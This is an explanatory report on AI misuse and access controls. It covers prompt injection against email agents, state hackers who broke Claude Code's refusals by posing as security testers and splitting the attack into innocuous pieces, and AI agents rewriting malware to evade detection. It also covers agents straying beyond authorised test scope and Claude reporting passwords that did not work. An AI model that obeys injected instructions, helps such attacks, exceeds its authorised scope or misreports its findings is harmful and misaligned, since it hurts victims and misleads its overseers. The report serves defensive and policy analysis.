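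Stronger logins would not have helped Maria. A passport check would confirm her identity, and a hardware passkey would confirm that she had logged in. Both would make the log look more convincing without showing who wrote the instructions. A provider that bans accounts based on their history could then ban Maria, and an employer could discipline her.

The real attacker may have no account with the AI provider. To find that person, an investigator must trace the email or web page, which usually means asking another company for its records. Microsoft was in a similar position after it found that its logs led only to its own customers.

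### Protecting keys and keeping better records

The simplest way to limit the damage from a stolen key is to make keys expire. If a company replaces its key every 90 days and the key is stolen at a random moment, the thief can use it for 45 days on average. With a token that lasts an hour, the average is 30 minutes. Microsoft advises customers to move important systems from API keys to Entra ID, its identity service, which issues tokens instead. Customers who stay with keys should replace them regularly and track who has access to them. But API keys are still the default for most Azure services, so customers have to do extra work to use tokens, the safer option.

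Short lifetimes help less against a thief who has broken into the customer's systems, because the thief may be able to request a new token whenever the old one expires. They also do little if the customer repeats the original mistake, for example by publishing the new key in the same place as the old one.

A provider can also restrict where a key works. It might accept requests only from the customer's own network, or require proof that a request comes from a particular device. To provide that proof, the device signs each request with a secret that never leaves it, so a copied key does not work by itself. These restrictions would have made a key found on a public website far less useful to Storm-2139. They are inconvenient for companies whose staff travel or whose software moves between servers, and they do not stop a thief who controls an approved device. In Maria's case, the agent would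 pass both checks.

Spending alerts can reveal a theft that other measures miss, but they work best against thieves who use a lot. Suppose a company normally spends $1,000 a day on AI and gets a warning at $1,500. A thief who uses $200 a day won't trigger it, and one with keys from 50 such companies could use $10,000 of AI a day without triggering any alerts. At an assumed price of ten cents each, 5,000 harmful images would cost $500, which would be easy to overlook if spread across several large customers. A hard spending limit caps the loss, but it may shut down the customer's own service when the thief uses up the budget.

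The most useful change for dealing with prompt injection is to have the log record separately what the user typed, what the developer's software added, what the agent read from outside and what the agent then did. In Maria's case, an investigator would see that she asked only for a summary, that the agent opened a stranger's email at 10:02 and that it sent the contract at 10:03. The investigator would then have good reason to clear Maria and look for the sender.

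Even a log like this shows only what the agent read before it acted, not which text caused the action. If the agent had read 40 emails and 12 web pages, finding the responsible one could take work. The log must also include copies of the outside material, because an attacker can change a web page after the attack. That means storing messages from people who never agreed to the AI provider's terms. The agent could ask Maria to approve any message to a new address, which would prevent some attacks and leave a clear record of her decision. But if it asked her 50 times a day, she would probably start approving requests without reading them, and the log would show that she had agreed to send the contract even if she hadn't read the request.

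## State hackers on Claude, and models that need no account

Microsoft's lawsuit threatened the members of Storm-2139 with exposure and possible arrest. Hackers who work for a government have less to fear, because their own country is unlikely to prosecute them or hand them over. If an AI provider finds such a group among its users, it can close the accounts, warn the victims and inform the authorities. But the group can then open new accounts, switch to another company or use an open-weight model, which anyone can run without an account because its developer has published its parameters.

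### The campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group was sponsored by the Chinese state and targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into "a handful" of them.

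The operators got Claude to cooperate by falsely claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Their software also gave Claude the attack in pieces that each looked like ordinary technical work. This is called a decomposition attack, which researchers had already tested in experiments.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness and using it to get in, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude's mistakes slowed the group down because the operators had to check its results. It sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery.

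Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. That fits the experiments on monitoring, in which a user's history revealed more than any single request. A genuine security tester might make any one of the group's requests, but few testers would work on 30 unrelated organisations at once. In its report, Anthropic does not say how many accounts the group used, how it opened them or how long it had used them before anyone noticed.

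Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the rest of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. Waiting to ban accounts until it had found the whole group, as it now tries to do with resellers, would have been more dangerous during a live break-in. In ten days, a single account running those one-to-four-hour attacks back to back could have completed between 60 and 240 of them.

### How strong the attribution is

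Anthropic named China as the sponsor without publishing its reasons. It also left out indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses and file names that other defenders can look for in their own records. Security researchers criticised the omission because it prevented them from checking the claims or searching for more victims. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking groups and their methods, more cautiously describes the group as having a "likely China nexus", which does not necessarily mean that the Chinese government ordered the attacks.

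Some of the published facts fit a state sponsor. The targets held information that an intelligence service would want, and Anthropic saw signs that the operators had passed lasting access to other teams after the first break-ins, though criminals also sell access to each other. Anthropic also called the operation well resourced and professionally coordinated, which would once have pointed towards a government. But by September 2026, Anthropic was warning that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an attack, because one person with AI can do work that used to take a skilled team.

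Anthropic may well have better evidence that it chose not to publish. But it could see the group's actions in its own logs, and had to infer who was paying for them.

The estimate of Claude's share of the work also rests partly on inference. Anthropic cites thousands of requests at the peak of the campaign, several per second. No person types that fast, so software must have sent them. But ordinary scanning programs are just as fast, so the speed alone does not show whether Claude, the operators' software or the operators themselves made the important decisions.

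### Three later cases

Anthropic explained its attributions more fully in September 2026. One case involved a Russian-speaking group that spied mainly on Ukrainian and European governments and on companies that supply military drones. Anthropic connected it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments have linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Some of the activity is also visible outside Anthropic's logs. In July, Microsoft had published its own report on how the group compromised hotel Wi-Fi to attack the guests who used it.

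Another case shows that a provider can learn a lot about the people behind an account without finding out who they work for. Anthropic traced a hacking operation to Chinese speakers who probably lived in the city of Changsha. Two were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group automatically collected material on foreign armed forces, which suggests work for a government, but Anthropic says all their hands-on break-ins targeted victims inside China. They may have been working for the state, practising for a career, selling what they stole, or some combination of these. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not name a sponsor.

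OpenAI's recent disclosures have concentrated on propaganda. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian influence operation. The closest parallel to Anthropic's hacking cases is OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), which describes how the company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that used the model for help with phishing and scripts. OpenAI found an overlap with hacking groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. Someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from the email address used to register at least one of the accounts, which helped connect that account to attacks elsewhere.

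| Case | Reported activity | Published grounds for attribution | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, China (Anthropic, 2025) | About 30 targets, a handful breached | None | Banned accounts over ten days, told victims and authorities, improved detection |
| Russian group (Anthropic, 2026) | More than 20 targets; stole email from at least eight organisations | Match with public reporting, methods, choice of targets, one operator's online handle | Disrupted the activity, strengthened safeguards, shared intelligence where appropriate |
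| Changsha group (Anthropic, 2026) | About 50 targets, including a government agency that lost citizens' records | Language, likely location, two operators' studies and careers | Banned accounts, added monitoring to find and ban related activity |
| China-linked accounts (OpenAI, 2025) | Phishing and scripting | Overlap with known groups, a registration email, apparent intelligence interests | Banned accounts |

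Anthropic does not say whether any of its three groups came back. The extra monitoring in the Changsha case suggests that it expected an attempt to return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a return, which it calls "recidivism", by a probably Russian influence operation rather than by hackers. The operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators.

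If a company stops seeing activity from a group, it cannot easily tell why. The group may have given up, opened accounts that nobody has connected to it, or switched to a different model.

### What a ban achieves against a government's hackers

A ban interrupts whatever a group is doing through the closed accounts, but perhaps only briefly. A government can easily pay for replacement accounts, and its hackers could also get back in with stolen keys. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers.

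GTG-1002 probably kept most of its tools. It relied on widely available open-source security programs, and its own software mainly connected these programs to Claude. Claude also recorded the campaign's progress in files so that another operator could take over. The group probably had copies of these files and could have given them to another model. Rebuilding the connecting software has since become easier. By September 2026, Anthropic was finding attackers who used public frameworks that reproduce much of what GTG-1002 had built.

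The group did lose access to Claude, at least for a while, and the Russian group's case shows why that can matter. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrote it until they no longer could. A ban leaves the existing malware in place, but the next time a security company learns to recognise it, the group has to rewrite it by hand or first connect another model.

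Warnings to victims probably do more good than the ban. Closing a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a ministry's network, and in the GTG-1002 case other teams may already have had access. The victim can shut them out only if it knows about the break-in. When a model has carried out much of the attack, the provider's logs may show which systems the intruders entered, what they copied and which passwords they used. Few other outsiders could give a victim such a detailed account. Anthropic says it notified affected organisations "as appropriate", but does not say how many it contacted or what they did.

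A warning also cannot undo a theft. The Russian group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency and spent several days analysing stolen software from a drone's vision system.

Investigations also help a provider recognise the next attacker. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then updated its classifiers to detect the most dangerous users and expanded its monitoring of high-risk behaviour. But this information comes only from attackers who use Claude, and a ban gives them a reason to leave. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, warns that the most capable attackers may choose open-source models or other providers, in which case Anthropic's data understates their activity.

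Attackers already combine models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different ones at different stages of their work. A company that bans such a group may therefore leave it with access to other companies' models, and may have seen only part of the operation.

### How far behind open-weight models are

When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer cannot log their requests, ban them, or recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous. A skilled user can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

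Running the largest models takes expensive hardware, so many users rent it through an account with a cloud company. But a company that only rents out servers does not normally read what its customers ask a model.

The capability gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the task. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January 2026, performed competitively with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured cybersecurity tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had come out in late November and GPT-5.2 in mid-December, which suggests a lag of about two months or less on such tasks. Kimi was weaker at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, the skills that worry governments most.

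Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that, by July, researchers were saying open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading American ones. Underground markets were also selling jailbroken and custom models. Kimi K2.7's success in Anthropic's tests after the June export order also suggests that open-weight models are catching up.

The best models have kept improving. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models recently solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaws. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency, called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" on 1 December 2026. So open-weight models can be close behind the best models on routine hacking and still fall further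 behind on the hardest problems.

### What attackers were using in autumn 2026

In November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers use software that security teams originally developed to test their own defences. The software directs a model through the stages of an attack. The NCSC said such attacks cost less largely because of the wide availability of this software, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

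The most widely discussed of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

Attackers can avoid having an account in their own name by using an open model or a reseller. A provider can still monitor and refuse requests that come through a reseller, but not those an attacker sends to an open model run privately. The NCSC's statement, as Martin quotes it, does not separate the two, so readers cannot tell from it how many of these attacks better account controls might have stopped.

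### Whether denying access still helps

The case against logins is strongest for ordinary attacks. If an open model can find an unpatched server and try a stolen password, an attacker does not need Claude or ChatGPT, and a provider that demands a passport inconveniences only its honest customers. The NCSC's findings support this. It said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Such attacks require patience and speed more than exceptional skill. Lawfare also considers open-weight models already extremely useful for organising offensive work.

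Defenders of access controls can reply that even a modest difference in skill compounds over a long attack. Suppose a break-in takes eight steps, and the best served model completes each step 90% of the time while an open model manages 80%. The served model completes the whole attack about 43% of the time and the open model about 17%. Against 30 targets, the served model would succeed about 13 times and the open model about five.

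Criminals who don't care whom they rob can make up the difference by attacking about 77 organisations instead of 30, which may cost them very little if the model is cheap to run. The extra attacks give defenders more activity to notice. The NCSC says that current attack software is easy to detect, but warns that future versions may be stealthier. Spies who need to get into one particular ministry can't switch to an easier target. They can try again, but each failure may alert the ministry. Keeping the best models from spies therefore matters more, although they are also better able to pay for a way around the controls.

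Attackers' behaviour is some evidence that they value the strongest models. The Russian and Changsha groups used Claude in 2026 even though capable open models were available and Anthropic had already publicised its ban on GTG-1002. Anthropic also describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. The criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days and stole other customers' keys, but failed to get the model. Someone who thought open models were just as good would have had little reason to do this.

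But these examples come from a provider that sees only the attackers who use its models. They show that some hackers still prefer Claude, but not how many have stopped using it or never started. To count those hackers, investigators would have to identify which model each attacker used from the victims' side, and the traces on a victim's network may not be enough to do so.

Anthropic found no hacking misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the period covered by its 2026 report, which ended in August. That is encouraging, but the public had access to Fable for only about two months of that period, and only selected organisations could use Mythos. Anthropic credits safeguards that greatly reduce the models' ability to perform harmful hacking tasks. Those safeguards apply to every user, so the result is little evidence of how much the account rules contributed. Anthropic also could only count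 the misuse it detected.

If an open-weight model reaches a given level of hacking skill several months after the best served model, account controls can keep that skill from some attackers for those months at most. Copying shortens the period further, if US agencies are right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Fable's answers. Defenders can use the time to run the stronger models on their own systems and fix the flaws they find. If a hospital patches a flaw before an open model can exploit it, the hospital stays protected from that flaw after open models catch up, though it may gain nothing if it takes a year to install the patch.

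## OpenAI's wider access for verified security researchers

Defenders can use the months before open-weight models catch up only if they can get help from the strongest models, which often refuse. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were running into high refusal rates because AI companies were trying to avoid giving criminals the same help. OpenAI responds by checking who the defenders are and then relaxing the safeguards for them. A mistaken approval therefore has worse consequences than usual, because it gives someone a model that refuses less.

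### One request, two purposes

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may want to fix the flaws, or may have obtained someone else's code and want to attack it. Either user would send the same request, and the same list of flaws would be the most useful answer to both. A better classifier wouldn't help much, because the two users differ in whether they own the code and what they do next.

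Attackers can give the same explanation in a prompt as legitimate users. The state-sponsored group that used Claude Code in 2025, for example, claimed to be testing its clients' defences. Identity verification gives the provider information from outside the conversation. A named member of a hospital's security team is more likely than an anonymous user to be doing defensive work, and has more to lose by lying.

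OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that wider access requires more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have authorisation. An ID check addresses only the first, because a passport doesn't show who owns a server, and a genuine security professional can still attack a system without permission. For targets and authorisation, OpenAI relies largely on what customers declare and on monitoring what they do.

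### From developer checks to hacking models

OpenAI began verifying organisations that use its API in April 2025, saying that "a small minority of developers" were deliberately breaking its rules. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, one person's ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. The current rule, in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, is stricter. A person can verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify more may lead to a block.

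OpenAI's identity check requires an original, physical government ID from a supported country and sometimes a selfie. OpenAI doesn't accept scans or digital driving licences. Its business check covers the organisation's legal name, address and official registration, which OpenAI may compare with public records. Depending on the product, OpenAI requires one or both checks.

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for hacking tasks. Individuals could complete an automated identity check to get fewer refusals, while a limited set of organisations received more permissive models. On 14 April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced GPT-5.4-Cyber for users willing to undergo further vetting. OpenAI trained this model to refuse security work less often and to help with reverse engineering,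 which means working out what a program does without its source code.

In August OpenAI divided the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general models for defensive work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained specifically for hacking. OpenAI released the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, at first to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

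Individual applicants must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. The company Persona checks their identity, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations describe their security work on a form, and the person who submits it shows a government ID.

### What approval unlocks

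In May, OpenAI showed how its models responded at three levels of access to requests involving a publicly known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit, though it offered to help find vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but would not run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared an attack on the live site and tested it on a local server. The published request contains no evidence that the user had permission to attack the site, so OpenAI had to rely on its earlier approval of the customer.

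OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue members, so passing the individual check made almost no difference on these requests. In the Red tier, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Blue is meant for more routine defensive work, for which OpenAI gives no comparable figure.

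The jump to 95% also helps any attacker who gets approved. Suppose 1,000 people each send one advanced request, and 50 of them are attackers. If they all use the ordinary model, about 14 defenders and one attacker get what they asked for. Now suppose vetting accepts 90% of the defenders and 10% of the attackers and gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, while everyone else keeps the ordinary model. About 814 defenders and five attackers then get what they asked for. Whether the wider access is worthwhile depends on how much harm each attacker can do and how quickly the defenders fix what they find.

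The rules at the end of 2026 were as follows. The Anthropic tiers date from October.

| Access | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Security conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations, governments | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but generally not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra | Hardware key for individuals; separate process for organisations |
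| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra | Separate approval |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations | OpenAI's newest hacking model | Further approval; API requests only from listed network addresses |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Mythos 5.1 with fewer blocks on defensive work | Data retention; phishing-resistant login |
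| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Mythos 5.1 with fewer blocks again, for simulated attacks | Data retention; stricter checks |

All members of the programme remain bound by OpenAI's policy on cyber abuse. They may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not steal data, deploy malware or resell their access. Even approved government users may not use the programme for offensive operations.

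At the Red level, some of these rules restrict what customers do more than what the model provides. In one of OpenAI's August examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber provided a tool that decrypts a browser's stored cookies without the computer's usual permission prompt. The tool could help a security tester show a client that its laptops are vulnerable or help a thief take over someone's accounts. The policy forbids using it for theft, though the model will already have provided it.

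OpenAI therefore also monitors what members do. Automated classifiers look for suspicious activity, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that a user's behaviour can trigger an automated review of their other conversations, sometimes followed by a human review and a ban. Approval doesn't include zero data retention, and an organisation that already has it must set up a separate system, Private Safety Processing, before using GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI warned in April that it might restrict its permissive models where it can see little of how customers use them, especially on other companies' platforms.

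Outsiders can't tell how well the vetting works. In April, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams. It has not published exactly how many members the programme has, how many applicants it rejected, or how many verified users it caught misusing a model. Its application page, *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, says the checks are not expected to prevent all misuse. OpenAI has also admitted a technical fault in its verification process, after which it removed some individuals from Blue and asked them to apply again. It did not say how many people this affected, or whether the fault had let in anyone it should have refused.

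### How a hardware passkey protects an account

A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, because the thief gets the relaxed safeguards along with it. OpenAI announced that individual members would need a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September 2026, though OpenAI's help page later gave existing members until 1 October. A passkey replaces the password with a calculation that only the right device can do:

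1. During registration, the member's physical security key creates two linked numbers. The private key stays inside the device, and OpenAI stores the public key.
2. At each login, OpenAI's website sends a new random number.
3. The member touches the device, which uses the private key to sign the random number together with information about the website the browser is really connected to.
4. OpenAI uses the public key to check that the signature is genuine and belongs to this login on its own site.

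This login method stops the most common ways of stealing an account. The member has no password to reuse or type into a fake page. If a fake page passes along OpenAI's random number, the device will not produce a signature that the real site accepts, because the web address is wrong. An attacker cannot reuse an old signature, because each login uses a different number. Someone who breaks into OpenAI's database finds only public keys, which can check signatures but not create them.

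Members must also turn on a setting that OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes. It disables passwords and account recovery by email or text message, so a thief who takes over a member's phone number can't use it to get in. OpenAI's staff cannot restore access either, so a member who loses every login method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

One weakness is that members can also sign in with a second passkey, which they may keep in, for example, a password manager that copies it between devices. A thief who gets into the password manager may then not need the physical key. Malicious software on a member's laptop could also use the account after the member has logged in. OpenAI shortens login sessions to limit this, but even a short session may give a thief enough time.

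Passkeys also work poorly for automated work, since a program running overnight has nobody to touch the device. Such programs usually use API keys instead. To limit the danger from stolen keys, OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from listed network addresses. Anthropic has gone further by requiring members of its Defense Access tier to stop using API keys by 15 December, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary of the programme.

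### Members who share or misuse their access

Hardware keys don't prevent deliberate sharing, since a member can lend out the key, log in on the attacker's computer, or paste in the attacker's questions and send back the answers.

FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* argues that hardware keys make compromised accounts harder to create and resell. This is convincing for stolen accounts, which a thief can no longer sell in bulk as a list of passwords, but less convincing for accounts sold by their owners. Still, with short sessions, the seller may have to keep helping the buyer log in, and the seller can't easily verify a second account if OpenAI bans the first.

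The stronger deterrent is that OpenAI knows the seller's name. Its terms for organisations forbid sharing or selling access and make the customer responsible for everything done with its credentials. If someone breaks the terms and a third party sues OpenAI, the customer must cover the cost, without the usual limits on its liability. A large security firm will take that seriously, but a front company with no assets, or an employee working secretly for a foreign government, probably won't.

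A login also does not show whether an AI agent will stay within its instructions. An honest member may authorise a test of one server and find that the agent has attacked another. OpenAI says that models with reduced safeguards carry this risk as well as the risk of misuse. Its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training protects third parties from an agent's mistakes, but a dishonest member could describe the victim's system as part of the authorised test.

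### Anthropic's narrower start with Mythos

Anthropic at first gave its strongest hacking model, Claude Mythos, to fewer customers. It ran two schemes at once for about six months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Project Glasswing gave Mythos to selected organisations that secure the most critical software, while a separate verification programme reduced the blocks on other Claude models for vetted professionals. An independent researcher could therefore get a less restricted Claude model, but not Mythos.

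A short list is easier to supervise because Anthropic can get to know a hundred organisations, talk to their security teams and notice when one behaves oddly, which isn't possible with thousands of individuals. But the June dispute over a South Korean telecommunications company showed that even a short list can include a customer the government distrusts. Selection also favours well-known organisations, though a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of software may need Mythos more than a bank with 500 security staff.

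Anthropic merged the two schemes on 6 October and opened Mythos 5.1 to applicants in three tiers, with individuals eligible for the lowest. Its programme is now close to OpenAI's, but on paper it gives individuals more access, since OpenAI keeps its specialist models for organisations. How much more access they get depends on what the Defense Access safeguards still block. Both companies reserve simulated attacks on live systems mainly for organisations. Anthropic has continued to add groups, making Mythos 5.2 available to verified US public-sector teams on 30 November (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

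Project Glasswing's results suggest that access is only part of the problem. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Finding flaws has become easy compared with the work that follows, which weakens the case for giving powerful models to more people who will search for flaws unless someone also has time to fix them.

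### Who counts as a defender

Critics object that these programmes let private companies decide who may use the best defensive tools. OpenAI partly agrees, and wrote in April that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised to use clear, objective criteria such as identity verification, and to automate more of the process over time.

OpenAI only partly keeps that promise in its current rules. Checking whether a passport is genuine is fairly objective, but according to its help page, the company also makes judgements about risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. Rejected applicants have little chance to dispute those judgements, because OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a verification decision or explain which checks led to it.

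There is a security reason not to explain rejections in detail, because an explanation would help a fraudulent applicant do better next time. But the lack of explanation makes things harder for people such as the member who described a problem in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum. The member had belonged to the programme since April, but the new security setting was not available for their work account. At the support team's suggestion, they opened a personal account, passed the identity check and were then refused. The rule of one account per person may be the reason, but the error message didn't include one. Without figures on rejections, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how common such cases are.

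Independent researchers are also limited to less access, because they cannot apply for Red as individuals, however skilled they are. Restricting Red to organisations makes some sense because an organisation usually has contracts that show what it may test and money to pay damages. But a researcher's employer is a rough measure of trustworthiness, and many independent researchers look for flaws in software that no company pays anyone to check.

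Access also depends on country, because OpenAI offers Daybreak only in some regions and accepts IDs only from supported countries. A paid plan and a security key are minor expenses in San Francisco but may not be in Lagos or Dhaka. OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits to defenders in February and now offers $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak* page. These credits help people who qualify and can't afford much usage, but they don't help anyone whose region or ID OpenAI doesn't accept.

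OpenAI's other response is to reach these people through intermediaries. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme in which firms such as IBM, Accenture and Cloudflare use the models on behalf of customers, who get no direct access. A company in an unsupported country might benefit if it can afford to hire such a firm. People everywhere also benefit when someone fixes a flaw in widely shared software, but researchers in poorer countries still have to wait for others to examine the software they depend on.

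Even some people who can pass the identity check criticize it. In *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, a developer objected to handing over a government ID just to use o3 and other widely advertised features, and argued that the policy had clearly not slowed down DeepSeek. The later copying of Claude through resellers supports the argument that such checks are ineffective. The privacy objection is weaker for Daybreak, because a model that writes working exploits is a better reason to ask for ID than an image generator is.

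### Protecting people who test the models

Trusted access is for people who use a model to test other software. Researchers who test the model itself can get the same ban as attackers, because someone looking for jailbreaks to report sends the same requests as someone who wants to use them.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that the fear of bans and lawsuits discourages this work. They asked AI companies for a legal safe harbour, which would be a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. They considered companies' own researcher programmes inadequate, partly because the company chooses who takes part and may favour people unlikely to embarrass it. They suggested that universities or other independent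 bodies could vouch for researchers instead, and that researchers should be able to appeal against suspensions.

Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have paid selected outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which protects those people. Daybreak adds little protection for other researchers. Its members may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and being approved does not by itself allow them to attack OpenAI's safeguards. The policy on cyber abuse allows research and education only if the activity doesn't enable real-world harm, and a researcher might not know what a jailbreak will produce before trying it.

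The terms for organisations also give members less protection than a safe harbour would. OpenAI can suspend a member at its sole discretion and without a refund. This makes sense during an attack, when waiting for a hearing could be disastrous, but it makes every unusual test a risk for a researcher who depends on the account for paid work. Amazon could report how it got past Fable's safeguards without much fear of a ban because it is one of Anthropic's largest investors, but a student who found the same technique would have had more reason to keep quiet.

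Companies can fairly object that attackers would claim to be researchers if doing so protected them from bans. Identity verification could make a safe harbour harder to abuse. A verified researcher could register a test in advance, specifying the model and kinds of request involved, and agree to report the results privately first. The provider could still pause the account if something looked dangerous, but it would already know whom to contact and what the test was supposed to look like.

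## Identity checks on ordinary Claude users

Since April 2026, Anthropic has asked some ordinary Claude users for ID. Security professionals who show ID to join OpenAI's or Anthropic's special programmes get a model that refuses less, but ordinary users usually get nothing extra for passing. Some say they lost accounts they had paid for.

### What Anthropic asks for

Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* says users may see a request for ID when they try to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. These reasons could cover almost any account, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it selects users for routine checks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) gives two narrower triggers: use from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and unauthorised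 resale.

The user needs an original government photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, digital driving licences, student cards and temporary paper IDs. A contractor, Persona, runs the process, which typically takes less than five minutes. Persona also checks individual applicants for OpenAI's Daybreak programme.

Persona stores the ID and the selfie. Anthropic decides how Persona may use them and how long it may keep them, but the help page gives no retention period. Anthropic's staff can open a record through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic says it does not copy the images to its own systems. It also says it uses the data only to confirm who someone is, and never to train its models. Persona's contract also lets it use the data to improve its fraud prevention.

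If a check fails because of a blurry photo or an expired document, the user can try again and then ask for help through a form. Anthropic can still close a user's account after they successfully prove their identity. Its listed reasons include repeated violations of its usage policy, opening the account from an unsupported location, and being under 18. Users banned after a check have to use a different form, which they can reach only by logging in with the banned account.

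Ordinary ChatGPT users are more likely to face an age check. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced software that estimates whether a user is under 18. Adults wrongly flagged as minors can correct the mistake with a selfie through Persona. Those who refuse get the restricted version meant for teenagers, a much milder penalty than losing the account. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reported that, from 20 November, OpenAI would also require approval for intermediary services that offer direct access to its models.

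### From the April checks to the November rules

Anthropic restricted Claude by location long before it asked users for passports. In November 2025, Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location* said users had to be physically in a supported location and have a phone number from one. A phone number is weak evidence of where someone is, since people keep their numbers when they move.

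The ID checks began in April. In June, Anthropic published a new privacy policy, which took effect on 8 July. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, it applied only to consumer accounts. ConductAtlas compared the old and new texts and found that Anthropic had added a category called "verification data". It includes the image of the ID, the details printed on it, the user's photo or video, and a facial geometry template, a set of measurements that software can use to compare faces. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* drew attention to the templates because they are biometric data.

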